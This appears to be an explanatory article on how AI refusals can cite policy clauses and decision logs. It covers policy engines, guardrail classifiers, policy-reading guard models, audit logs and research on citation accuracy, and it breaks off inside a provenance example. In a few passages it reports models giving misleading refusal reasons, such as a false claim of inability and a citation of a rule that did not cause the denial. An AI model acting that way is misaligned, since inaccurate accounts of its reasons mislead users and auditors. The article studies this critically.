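# AI refusals that cite rules or logs, and what the citations do for trust and accuracy

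## What a refusal can give as its reason

AI systems regularly issue refusals, responses in which they decline to do all or part of what someone asked. For example, a chatbot turns down a request for malware, a company's software stops an AI agent (a program in which a language model acts by calling other software) from opening a database, or a platform's moderation system removes a post. The decision behind a refusal, "allowed" or "not allowed", is the verdict. Many refusals come with no reason or only a general one. A system can also give a reason that the recipient can trace and an auditor can look up, by naming the provision it applied (one identifiable rule or clause in a written policy, law or specification) and the stored record it relied on. Giving a traceable reason doesn't necessarily lead people to trust the system or judge its refusals better, and the effect depends a good deal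 on which kind of reason a study tested.

### The customer-list case

In an invented example, a sales manager asks her company's assistant at 10:42 one morning to export the customer list to a spreadsheet. Clause 4.2 of the company's written Data Policy reads "no export of personal data without an approved ticket". The assistant's software looks for an approved ticket and finds none, so the export does not happen. The assistant might word this refusal in six ways, each giving a different kind of reason.

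| What the refusal gives | Wording | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "I can't help with that request." | Nothing |
| A claim of inability | "I don't have the ability to export files." | Whether the assistant exports other files |
| An ethical reason | "Sharing customers' details would violate their privacy." | The argument, on its merits |
| A bare appeal to policy | "Our policy doesn't allow this." | Little, unless she guesses which policy |
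| The exact clause | "Data Policy 4.2: no export of personal data without an approved ticket." | Whether the clause exists, has this wording and covers her request |
| The clause with the log entry | The same, plus "Ticket lookup at 10:42: no approved ticket." | All of that, and whether anyone had approved a ticket by 10:42 |

A rule citation names the provision a verdict is based on, as in the last two rows. A log citation points to a recorded event or stored fact, as only the last row does. The manager learns from the provision that a ticket and an approval would change the answer. The log entry shows her which fact the verdict depended on, and if she knows that her director approved a ticket at 10:30, she also learns where to look for the mistake.

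The claim of inability is false here, since the assistant would export the list as soon as a ticket came through. In other cases, inability is harder to separate from prohibition. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sort refusals into 16 categories, divided between those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. They gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model lacks the means to draw it and a content rule forbids it, so a message that gives either reason is true but incomplete. A model may also claim inability when something else prevents it from complying. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that said it was unable to help in policy-sensitive areas after showing the ability in neighbouring ones.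 The paper treats a genuine lack of information as one possible explanation and does not rank its own above the others, so I would cite it only to show that a statement of inability need not give the real reason.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ethical reasons from policy reasons by where they put the responsibility. A policy reason places the boundary outside the model, in guidelines or a provider's rules, while in giving an ethical reason the model implicitly judges the request itself to be wrong. An ethical reason doesn't fit the customer list, because the same export would be fine with an approved ticket.

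In von Recum and colleagues' scheme, the category closest to the customer-list case is "chain of command", which covers refusals that follow from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They found few examples because most public training sets contain no system messages, and they left the category out of the data they used to train and evaluate their classifiers. Public data therefore contain few refusals that could cite a company's own rule.

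### Who made the verdict

The manager may read a first-person refusal as the chat model's own decision, and it may be. If so, one model produced both the verdict and the wording, possibly after written reasoning (its chain of thought) that she never sees. But the verdict may just as well have come from a guardrail model, a separate model that checks requests, answers or actions against a policy, or from a policy engine, conventional software that evaluates formally written rules and returns a decision. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for customers who run various companies' models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, traces refusals to the model's safety training, the model provider's acceptable use policy and the platform's own protections.

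AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how a guardrail first checks the user's input. If the guardrail intervenes, the service discards the chat model's output and returns a message that someone configured in advance. If the input passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer and can overwrite it.

Infor, a business-software company, includes a sample response in *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* that has the model label "CLAUDE", after Anthropic's chat model, and the text "Blocked due to policy violation." The same record shows that a guardrail blocked the input after flagging it for violence. It lists zero input tokens and zero output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so Claude wrote nothing. A user who saw only the label and the text would think that Claude had made the decision and written the message, and would not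 know which policy had been violated.

Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes as ordinary text, errors from checks on the input, and refusals by classifiers. Classifiers are models that sort content into categories, and here they monitor the exchange as the answer streams out. A classifier refusal reaches the developer with a category such as "cyber" and one sentence of general explanation. Anthropic advises the developer to write a friendlier message for the user, so the user may read a message written by someone who had no part in the decision to refuse.

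In AWS documentation for the model Claude Fable 5, the explanation given for a refusal is that the request "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". The explanation includes a subject area but names no clause of the policy. Yet according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a different Claude model will in most cases answer what the first one declined. If another model will answer, the first model's classifiers explain the refusal better than the policy does, since the policy presumably covers both models.

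The nearest real counterpart for the customer-list case is a policy engine. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces one that runs outside the agent's code. A gateway intercepts each request the agent makes to a tool, checks it against the company's rules, and allows or denies it. AWS's documentation for the product adds that the system logs every enforcement decision. A decision log is the stored record of a verdict, with its inputs, time and policy version, and the 10:42 entry would most naturally come from one.

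In such an arrangement, the engine decides and the chat model writes the explanation the manager reads. The chat model can repeat the clause and the lookup result if the engine passes them on. If the engine passes on only a denial, the chat model has to find a reason elsewhere. It might cite a clause from a Data Policy among its documents, which would look just as authoritative to the manager as a clause the engine applied.

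### Trust, reliance and accuracy

A citation is correct if the provision it names exists, is quoted accurately and applies to the case. It is faithful if it names what actually caused the refusal. Suppose a policy engine blocks a manager's export because her account has expired. The chat model receives only the denial and cites clause 4.2, which requires an approved ticket. The citation is correct, because she has no ticket, but unfaithful, because the expired account caused the denial. She will waste a morning getting a ticket that doesn't unblock the export.

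"Accuracy" can refer to the verdict, to the citation or to the person's judgement of the verdict, and one can easily be right while another is wrong. Suppose the director approved a ticket at 10:30, but the assistant refused the export after checking a copy of the ticket list from 10:00. The refusal cites clause 4.2, which exists, is quoted exactly, governs the export and is the clause the system applied. The refusal is still wrong, and a manager who accepts it because the citation is correct makes a wrong decision. Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right after a person has seen the system's verdict, would count that decision as an error.

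Trust is a person's stated belief that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's verdict, especially whether she accepts it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats trust as a psychological state and overreliance as a behaviour. It describes the relation between trust and reliance as non-linear, because people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. For example, the manager may distrust the assistant but still drop the export because she has a meeting to get to.

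Overreliance means accepting a wrong verdict, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and potentially just as harmful as overreliance. In the customer-list case, underreliance would mean working around a correct refusal.

Researchers commonly measure overreliance by checking whether people adopted an AI's correct and incorrect outputs. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that this measure cannot distinguish a reasoned decision to rely on the AI from blind compliance. The problem is, if anything, worse with refusals, because people can ignore bad advice but not a block. A manager who gives up after a refusal may have been persuaded or may just have no way to proceed.

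A citation can raise decision accuracy and overreliance at the same time. If an assistant refuses 100 exports, 90 of them rightly, and managers contest ten refusals at random, on average they contest nine right refusals and one wrong one. They therefore make the right decision in 82 of the 100 cases. With a citation so convincing that they contest none, decision accuracy rises to 90%, but overreliance also rises, because managers now accept all ten wrong refusals instead of nine. Trust, as measured by a questionnaire, would probably rise too. To raise decision accuracy and reduce overreliance together, the citation has to direct managers' challenges towards the ten wrong refusals.

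### How often models appeal to policy

Li and colleagues counted the reasons that models give for refusing when nobody tells them which kind to use. They put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 model configurations, made up of 12 models, four of which they ran both with and without a reasoning mode. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm and came from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse requests, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Of the 3,200 responses, 2,461 were outright refusals in the model's own words, and the researchers assigned each of these one main reason. Another 120 responses complied in part, and their reasons were not coded.

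| Main reason | What falls under it | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Harm, impropriety, coercion or illegality of the requested act | 1,727 | 70.2% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 567 | 23.0% |
| Policy | The system's own rules, guidelines, training or programming | 148 | 6.0% |
| Incapacity | Missing access, tools, knowledge or personhood | 19 | 0.8% |

The averages combine older and newer models that behave differently. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and the two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 77% and 68%. Li and colleagues note that these three are older than the rest and often repeated a fixed phrase. When they are excluded from the same counts, the share of refusals with no reason falls to 9% and the share with an ethical reason rises to 84%, while the policy share stays at about 6%. The newer models therefore give reasons more often, and nearly all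 of the additional reasons are ethical. Policy reasons were most frequent in Gemini 2.5 Pro (21% of its refusals) and Grok 4.20 (14%), while GPT-4o gave no policy reasons in 157 refusals.

A language model, GPT-5.5, did the coding at scale, so the figures depend on its accuracy. To check it, two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses, of which 77 were refusals. They agreed on every reason, a Cohen's kappa of 1.0 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement is less impressive because coders had already discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook over three pilot rounds. GPT-5.5 matched the agreed human label in 72 of the 77 cases, a kappa of 0.86. That is accurate enough to establish that ethical reasons dominate. The policy figure is less certain, because the error rate of 5 in 77 is about as large as the share of refusals that cite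 policy, and a sample of 77 would contain only about five such refusals if it resembled the full set.

The 70% is a share of main reasons as one codebook defines them, and the codebook's rule for mixed reasons adds some noise. When a response gave more than one reason, only the one nearest the refusal phrase counted. A message saying that the request would hurt people and that the model's guidelines rule it out could therefore be coded as ethics or policy, depending on word order. Von Recum and colleagues had handled the same overlap differently. They gave ethics no category of its own because they noticed that many refusals appeal to it, mostly alongside some other reason.

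Two features of the sample limit how far its results apply to a workplace assistant. All the prompts were harmful, in categories such as violent crime and hate, where a moral objection is easy to find, whereas exporting a customer list is an ordinary business request that a company rule happens to restrict. Li and colleagues also left out 58 cases in which the provider's service blocked the request and the model wrote nothing, so their figures exclude refusals of the kind in Infor's example. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 accounted for 38 of the 58 cases.

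The "policy" category covers any appeal to the system's own rules, and the codebook's examples include "It goes against my programming". The customer-list refusal, which cites a clause and a log entry, would most likely go into this category too. A refusal that cited an article of a data-protection law would probably go under ethics, which includes illegality. Li and colleagues did not count cited provisions separately, so their 6% is neither the rate at which models cite provisions nor an upper limit on that rate.

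## How a system attaches a rule to a verdict

To cite a rule, a system must link its verdict to a piece of written policy, and there are four common ways to do this. A policy engine returns the formal rule that matched. A classifier returns a category code, and other software turns the code into policy text. A guardrail model reads the policy together with the request and names the clause. A chat model recalls a rule from its training. These methods would handle the customer-list request differently, and they can get the citation wrong in different ways.

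### Policy engines

Before an engine can apply clause 4.2, a programmer has to translate it into code. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has its own language for this, Rego. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a Rego rule can build a set of values instead of returning only true or false, so a company can use one to collect reasons for a denial:

```
package export

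deny contains msg if {
    input.action == "export"
    input.personal_data
    not input.ticket_approved
    msg := "Data Policy 4.2: no export of personal data without an approved ticket"
}
```

At 10:42 the assistant's software sends the engine the facts of the request: the action is an export, the file holds personal data, and the ticket lookup found no approval. All three conditions hold, so the engine adds the message to the set and returns it:

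```
{"deny": ["Data Policy 4.2: no export of personal data without an approved ticket"]}
```

With an approved ticket, the set would be empty and the export would go ahead. The engine returns a string that a programmer typed, without reading the Data Policy. If the company renumbers its clauses and nobody edits the string, the manager gets a citation to the wrong clause. The string also doesn't have to cite anything. The sample rule in Snyk's *Rego for beginners part 2* returns "User is denied access", which is no more useful to the manager than a refusal with no reason.

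Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, returns identifiers instead of messages. Clause 4.2 might become:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource == Dataset::"customer_list")
unless { context.ticket_approved };
```

A second rule would permit sales managers to export files in general. After each decision, as Cedar's *Struct Diagnostics* explains, a program can ask for the IDs of the policies that contributed to it. AWS's *DeterminingPolicyItem* shows what comes back from Amazon's hosted version:

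```
"determiningPolicies":[{"policyId":"SPEXAMPLEabcdefg111111"}]
```

The manager can't use that ID until other software looks up the clause it stands for. The service in NVIDIA's *Diagnostics API* also returns the Cedar text of every matching policy. Its sample response lists a rule that permits everyone to read from storage, then a rule that forbids one user, and the forbidding rule takes priority. An interface that displayed only the first match would explain a denial with a rule that allows the request.

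Cedar can also deny a request when no rule matches. According to Cedar's documentation, requests are denied by default, a matching permit rule allows them, and any matching forbid rule overrides the permit. Suppose the programmer had instead written clause 4.2 as a rule permitting export when there is an approved ticket. The manager would still get a denial, but the list of determining policies would be empty. Whether the refusal can cite clause 4.2 therefore depends on whether the programmer wrote it as a forbid rule or a permit rule.

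The two versions of the rule also behave differently when the ticket system is down and supplies no value. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so it ignores the forbid rule, applies the general permit rule, and allows the export. It records the forbid rule's ID in the diagnostics. In Rego, `not input.ticket_approved` is true when the value is missing, so the engine refuses the export and cites clause 4.2, even though nobody has established whether a ticket exists. A careful programmer can guard against either outcome, but the written clause doesn't specify which one the company would want.

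### Classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled under a policy. The classifier learns to separate examples that violate the policy from those that don't, but it "never actually sees the safety policy". Any citation has to come from a table that somebody wrote to match the classifier's categories to policy text.

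Meta's Llama Guard language models do this job with a fixed list of categories in the prompt. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the first line of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe", and that an unsafe verdict has a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as S7 for privacy. If Llama Guard answered "unsafe" and "S7" to the manager's request, the company's software could translate S7 into clause 4.2 and show her a citation that looks the same as the policy engine's.

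That citation would be close to a guess. S7 would also cover a stalker asking for a home address, so the code can't show which of a company's several privacy rules applies. The standard categories also don't account for tickets, and the classifier would presumably give the same answer before and after the director's approval. The classifier is more likely to answer "safe", because the request is so ordinary.

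*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that. The researchers tested Qwen3Guard-Gen, another guard with fixed categories, on DynaBench, a set of conversations that each come with custom rules. Even with these rules in the prompt, the model kept sorting by its own categories. The larger version flagged 6 of the 267 violations.

Sometimes a system blocks a request but has no category to cite. *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the model's score is the probability that its first token is "unsafe", and that operators can set their own threshold on the score. An operator who blocks at 30% will block some requests for which the model's most probable answer is "safe", and a "safe" answer has no second line listing the violated categories.

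A company can customize the categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for the first Llama Guard offers the prompt as a template for doing so, and a company could add clause 4.2 to the list. It would then be using Llama Guard as a guardrail model that reads the policy, which is not the use Meta primarily trained it for.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of guardrails on rules from real policies. The researchers gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, human resources and general regulation, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule and similar examples that comply. The researchers ran 19 guardrails on these examples and reported F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations)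 with recall (the share of violations that the guardrail flags).

The examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, come closest to the customer list. MDJudge 2 scored highest on them, at 81.7. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail scored 43.6 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.5. Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4 but Llama Guard 4 scored only 6.0, even though the family's average on Instagram's rules roughly doubled between the first version and the fourth. So a newer version doesn't necessarily cover a particular rule better.

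None of these figures measures whether a guardrail cites the right rule. Every violating example in POLY-GUARD comes from a known rule, but Kang and colleagues scored only whether a guardrail flagged the example, so flagging a GDPR violation as a violent crime would have counted as correct.

### Guardrail models that read the policy

A guardrail model of the third type receives the company's own rules each time it makes a decision. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, state the task formally. Given a policy P = {p₁, ..., p_K} of K clauses and some content x, the model f must return a verdict and the set of clauses that x violates:

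f(P, x) = (y, P\*), where y is "safe" or "unsafe" and P\* ⊆ {1, ..., K}.

P\* is empty when the verdict is "safe". If clause 4.2 is third in the list the software supplies, the right answer for the manager's request is y = unsafe and P\* = {3}.

The 3 is only a position in that list, so the surrounding software has to turn it back into "Data Policy 4.2" and insert the wording. Because the model never writes out the clause, it cannot misquote it. A simple check can also reject a number that isn't in the list, as Feng and colleagues do. The software then handles two of the three requirements for a correct citation, that the provision exists and that the quotation is accurate, but the model still has to choose a clause that applies.

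To choose well, the model needs the relevant facts in x. If x contains only the manager's message and not the result of the ticket lookup, the model has to guess whether the manager has approval. The clause's wording also matters. Feng and colleagues point out that a ban on attempting an operation and a ban on completing it can lead to different verdicts on the same failed attempt. A strict reading of "no export" covers only exports that happen, so a guardrail that checks requests in advance has to judge whether a request would lead to one.

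OpenAI's version is gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, with downloadable weights. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes its reasoning and then a conclusion. It is based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. Developers can read the reasoning, but OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that it can include language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

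### The design of Latent Policy Guardrail

Writing out the reasoning takes time, often several seconds per request. Latent Policy Guardrail, or LPG, which Li, Zhao and Xiao published in May 2026, is an attempt to keep the reasoning steps while leaving out most of the words. The steps come from worked examples by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It received the correct verdict and clauses in advance so that its reasoning would lead to the right answer. Each example has three stages:

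1. Intent analysis works out what the user wants, including anything hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical. The manager wants a spreadsheet of customers, and nothing suggests a disguise.
2. Policy analysis picks out the clauses that might apply and checks each one. Clause 4.2 covers the export, and there is no approved ticket.
3. The verdict is a short string, here "unsafe, policy 3".

The finished model puts only its verdict into readable words. It works through the intent stage in four steps and the policy stage in six, and at each step it feeds its hidden state (a long list of numbers) back into itself where a word would normally go. Li, Zhao and Xiao call these "latent tokens". To give them useful content, training makes the model reconstruct a short written summary of each stage from its latent tokens. Training also moves the model's hidden states closer to those of a model that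 reasons in words, at the end of each stage and at the point where the verdict begins. That last part matters most, since accuracy on one test set fell by nearly 20 points without it.

The components that help reconstruct the summaries are discarded after training, so an auditor of the deployed model can't read them. The manager therefore sees the clause in the output but not the missing ticket. If the model took the failed lookup into account, that stays in its hidden states, and the software would have to fetch the log entry from elsewhere.

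LPG averaged 748 milliseconds per case on one A100 graphics processor, much faster than the 8,383 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of similar size that reasons in words. DynaGuard-4B, a guard that can answer without reasoning first, averaged 232. LPG's latent steps seem to be worth the extra half-second, because accuracy on a modified version of DynaBench dropped from 72.2% to 68.1% without them.

The headline accuracy of 84.5% is harder to interpret because it averages two test sets. Most of LPG's lead comes from GuardSet-X, where it scored 96.9% after training on about 7,500 examples from the same source. On the modified DynaBench it scored 72.2%, about level with the larger DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%. All of these figures measure only whether the verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" was correct. Li, Zhao and Xiao present the cited clause as a benefit for auditors, but they don't report how often LPG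 cites the right one, although they could have, since each GuardSet-X example is tied to exactly one policy item. The omission is common. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests guardrails on 59,997 pairs of a policy and a record of an agent's actions, and it also scores only their verdicts on whether there was a violation.

### How often the named clause is right

OpenAI came closer to measuring this with gpt-oss-safeguard. In an internal test, it gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the model's labels were correct under all of them. The 120b version was right in 46.3% of cases and the 20b version in 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI used to make the larger safeguard model, 32.5%.

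The 46.3% score may understate how accurately the model applies each policy, because one wrong label makes the whole case count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each case involved, but a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. The test also scores labels under whole policies, so it wouldn't detect a model that applied the right policy but pointed to the wrong clause in it.

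Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the clauses directly in *SafePyramid*. They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and paired each with three policies of increasing difficulty. In the first, each rule applies on its own. The second adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one. The third expresses similar rules in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety policies. The policies average 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third, and a typical conversation breaks about six of them. A model gets credit only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

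| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

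The drop for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, from 38.6% to 2.0%, is striking because exceptions are common in company policies. Most of the loss disappears when the model judges one rule at a time. But in that set-up, the software has already arranged the relevant parts of the policy around each rule, so the model doesn't have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule. The set-up also takes about 29 model calls to check an average second-level policy.

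When rules were independent, models often matched a keyword and overlooked its context. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a statement that the chatbot had only reported or denied as one it endorsed. When rules had exceptions, models often applied one mistakenly because of a single phrase. If the Data Policy waived the ticket in emergencies, a manager who wrote "this isn't an emergency, but" might get the waiver.

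These percentages probably understate how well a guardrail would cite clause 4.2, because finding all of six broken rules is much harder than finding one, and a near miss counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also report a more forgiving measure. It combines the rules listed by the model and the answer key, and gives the share that appear in only one of the two lists. GPT-5.5's share was 10.3% at the first level and 15.3% at the second. The answer key may contain errors, because language models wrote the policies and settled the labels by majority vote, though human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled.

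Feng and colleagues' results from September 2026 allow a more direct estimate. The team reports how often a model's verdict was right and how often it named the complete set of violated rules, on DynaBench and on their own AdaptiveSafety, which consists mainly of records of AI agents' actions. Both scores include cases with no violation, where the right set of rules is empty. Subtracting those cases shows how often a model that correctly flagged a violation also named exactly the right rules.

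| Model and test set | Violations flagged | Exactly the right rules named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AdaptiveSafety | 469 of 500 | 235 (50%) |
| AdaGuard-8B, AdaptiveSafety | 411 of 500 | 287 (70%) |
| GPT-5.2, DynaBench | 200 of 267 | 199 (99.5%) |
| AdaGuard-8B, DynaBench | 200 of 267 | 167 (84%) |

Feng and colleagues trained their own guardrail, AdaGuard-8B, on data like that in AdaptiveSafety, so its lead over GPT-5.2 there is unsurprising. GPT-5.2's two results are more informative. When it correctly flagged a violation, it named exactly the right rules half the time on one test set and almost always on the other.

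The number of broken rules probably explains part of the gap. The published totals imply that each violating case in DynaBench breaks exactly one rule, whereas a case in AdaptiveSafety can break several, and its policy can contain as many as 100 rules. The kind of rule may explain more. Zhang and colleagues complain that DynaBench's rules are often simple instructions such as "Never use emojis", which are hard to confuse with one another.

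The customer-list case resembles DynaBench because the manager breaks one clause, and AdaptiveSafety because a model might mistakenly pick one of the other clauses about personal data. On AdaptiveSafety, only 44% of the rules that GPT-5.2 named had been violated. A manager who received citations this inaccurate would spend a lot of time on clauses unrelated to her export.

### Chat models that recall a specification

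A chat model may refuse a request without any policy text in its context. OpenAI says that its main reasoning models "learn our safety policies directly" through a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches them what the policies require and how to reason about them. When a user makes a request, the model recalls the relevant rule, decides whether it applies, and writes both the verdict and the explanation.

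This suits a provider's own rules, which are the same for every user. It doesn't suit the customer list, because the company's Data Policy was presumably not in the training data. Asked for a reason, the model could give a general one or make up a clause that sounds like part of a data policy. Even if a company trained a model on its own policy, the model might keep citing the old clause 4.2 after the text had changed.

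It is an open question how often chat models misquote the rules they have learned, and neither of OpenAI's two documents gives a rate. The technical report includes a loosely related test, SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, so it nearly always gave an answer. Obscure facts are harder to recall than policy text that appeared many times in a model's training data, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a fluent quotation from memory is accurate.

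Software can search the current policy for the quoted words and withhold the citation if they aren't there. That would catch invented clauses and outdated wording, but not a real clause that doesn't apply. The other remedy is to put the policy in the chat model's prompt, which in effect turns the chat model into a guardrail model that also replies to the user.

### Cost, speed and vague rules

The last column of the table below uses a deliberately vague rule, "no export without a good business reason".

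| Mechanism | Speed and running cost | Changing a rule | Handling the vague rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | No language model runs, so it should be the fastest and cheapest | A programmer edits and tests the code | Cannot decide until a person or another system supplies a yes or no |
| Fixed-category classifier | One short answer from a small model | Retraining, or a new category in the prompt where the model allows it | Imitates past labels, if enough exist |
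| Guardrail model | From about 0.2 to 8 seconds in Li, Zhao and Xiao's tests | Somebody edits the policy text | Interprets it, with the error rates above |
| Chat model | No extra call, since it is answering anyway | Retraining | Interprets what it remembers of it |

More reasoning can improve a guardrail model's citations, but it also raises the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning effort. The extra reasoning made little difference on independent rules, but on a score that gives credit for near matches, it added 5.5 points for rules with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points for the invented framework. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 cost much less than GPT-5.5 and came within about two points of its average on that score.

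OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, it uses small classifiers to select content for closer review. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel so that the user doesn't have to wait.

It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with plenty of labelled data may therefore get its most accurate verdicts from such a classifier, but the classifier was never given the policy, so its citations depend on a lookup table.

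A company can combine mechanisms, and clause 4.2 is a good candidate for this. A policy engine can check whether a ticket has approval, because approval is a recorded fact. Deciding whether the file contains "personal data" can require judgement, for instance if it lists only company names and switchboard numbers. A guardrail model could classify the file and pass the result to the engine, which would apply the clause and return the citation. The classification would then be the weak point, and a refusal that cited only clause 4.2 would hide it. The message to the manager should therefore also include the fact that a model classified her file as personal data.

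## How a system cites a log entry

A rule citation leaves out the fact that made the rule apply. In the customer list example, that fact is the failed ticket lookup. The manager can hardly dispute a clause her own company wrote, but she may know that the fact is wrong. To cite the fact, the system has to store it when it makes its decision, under an identifier that it can include in the refusal.

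### What the entry has to contain

Open Policy Agent, the engine that ran the Rego version of clause 4.2, can store entries of this kind. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, once an operator switches logging on, the engine returns a `decision_id` with each verdict, and the assistant can print that ID in its refusal. With the engine's real field names and invented values, the 10:42 entry might look like this:

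```
{
  "decision_id": "c41f-1042",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T10:42:00Z",
  "requested_by": "10.0.3.17:51820",
  "bundles": {"data_policy": {"revision": "2026-09-15"}},
  "path": "export/deny",
  "input": {
    "user": "sales_manager",
    "action": "export",
    "resource": "customer_list",
    "personal_data": true,
    "ticket_approved": false
  },
  "ids": ["data-policy-4.2"],
  "result": ["Data Policy 4.2: no export of personal data without an approved ticket"]
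}
```

Anyone who wants to reconstruct the verdict later needs seven things from it.

| What the entry must hold | Field | What a reviewer can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `decision_id` | Which refusal this entry belongs to |
| Time | `timestamp` | Whether the director approved a ticket before or after the check |
| Request | `input` | Who asked for what |
| Facts consulted | `input`, or `nd_builtin_cache` if the rule fetched them itself | Whether the verdict depended on a missing ticket |
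| Policy version | `revision` | Which wording of the clause was in force |
| Matched rule | `ids` | Which provision the engine applied |
| Verdict | `result` | What the engine told the assistant |

A programmer has to supply some of this information. `requested_by` identifies the program that queried the engine, here the assistant's server, so the company has to add the manager's name to the input. The engine normally fills in `ids` only if somebody has given the rules identifiers. If the ID were missing from this entry, the reviewer could rely on the message under `result`, but if the rule returned only `true`, the reviewer would have to guess which rule applied.

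The entry can also show the cause of a refusal when the clause can't. The Rego rule gives the same message when the ticket system is down as when there is no approved ticket, but during an outage the log entry has no `ticket_approved` line. A manager who could see that the line was missing would report the outage instead of applying for a second ticket.

If the rule itself queries the ticket system, Open Policy Agent records the reply in `nd_builtin_cache`, a field for debugging and replaying decisions. When a log entry is too large to upload, it drops this field and sends the rest. A reviewer would then have the clause and the verdict but not the ticket system's reply that links them.

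Replaying a verdict requires more than the engine's own data. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for software that manages agents, requires a record of every input that influenced the decision, including classifier outputs. In the customer-list case, a guardrail model may have supplied `"personal_data": true`. The model might classify the file differently next time, so the log has to keep the output from 10:42.

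### When the policy has changed since

Suppose the company amends clause 4.2 at noon to allow exports of fewer than 500 records without a ticket, and the manager's list has 300. When she looks up the clause that afternoon, it permits her export, so the refusal seems to cite the wrong rule, although the citation was correct at 10:42. The help desk can use the revision number in the log to find the earlier text, provided the company has kept it.

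For a language model, "the policy version" includes the model and its prompts as well as the policy. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which fine-tuned model and prompt templates were in use that day, and who approved them. In many real deployments, they write, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They propose versioning prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording each approval alongside the change it authorised.

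Without version numbers, people outside the company can only detect that something has changed. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rose substantially, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers could point to news events at the time but couldn't establish whether OpenAI had altered a policy, a model or a filter. A version number on each refusal would have narrowed the possible causes.

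### Provenance graphs

The log entry records that `ticket_approved` was false, but not where the value came from. A provenance graph does, by linking a result to the data and steps that produced it. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), builds such graphs from entities (such as files and decisions), activities (things that happened) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Named relations connect them. For the version of the case in which the assistant consulted an old copy of the ticket list, part of the graph would be:

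```
verdict           wasGeneratedBy     policy_check_1042
policy_check_1042 used               export_request
policy_check_1042 used               ticket_list_copy
policy_check_1042 wasAssociatedWith  policy_engine
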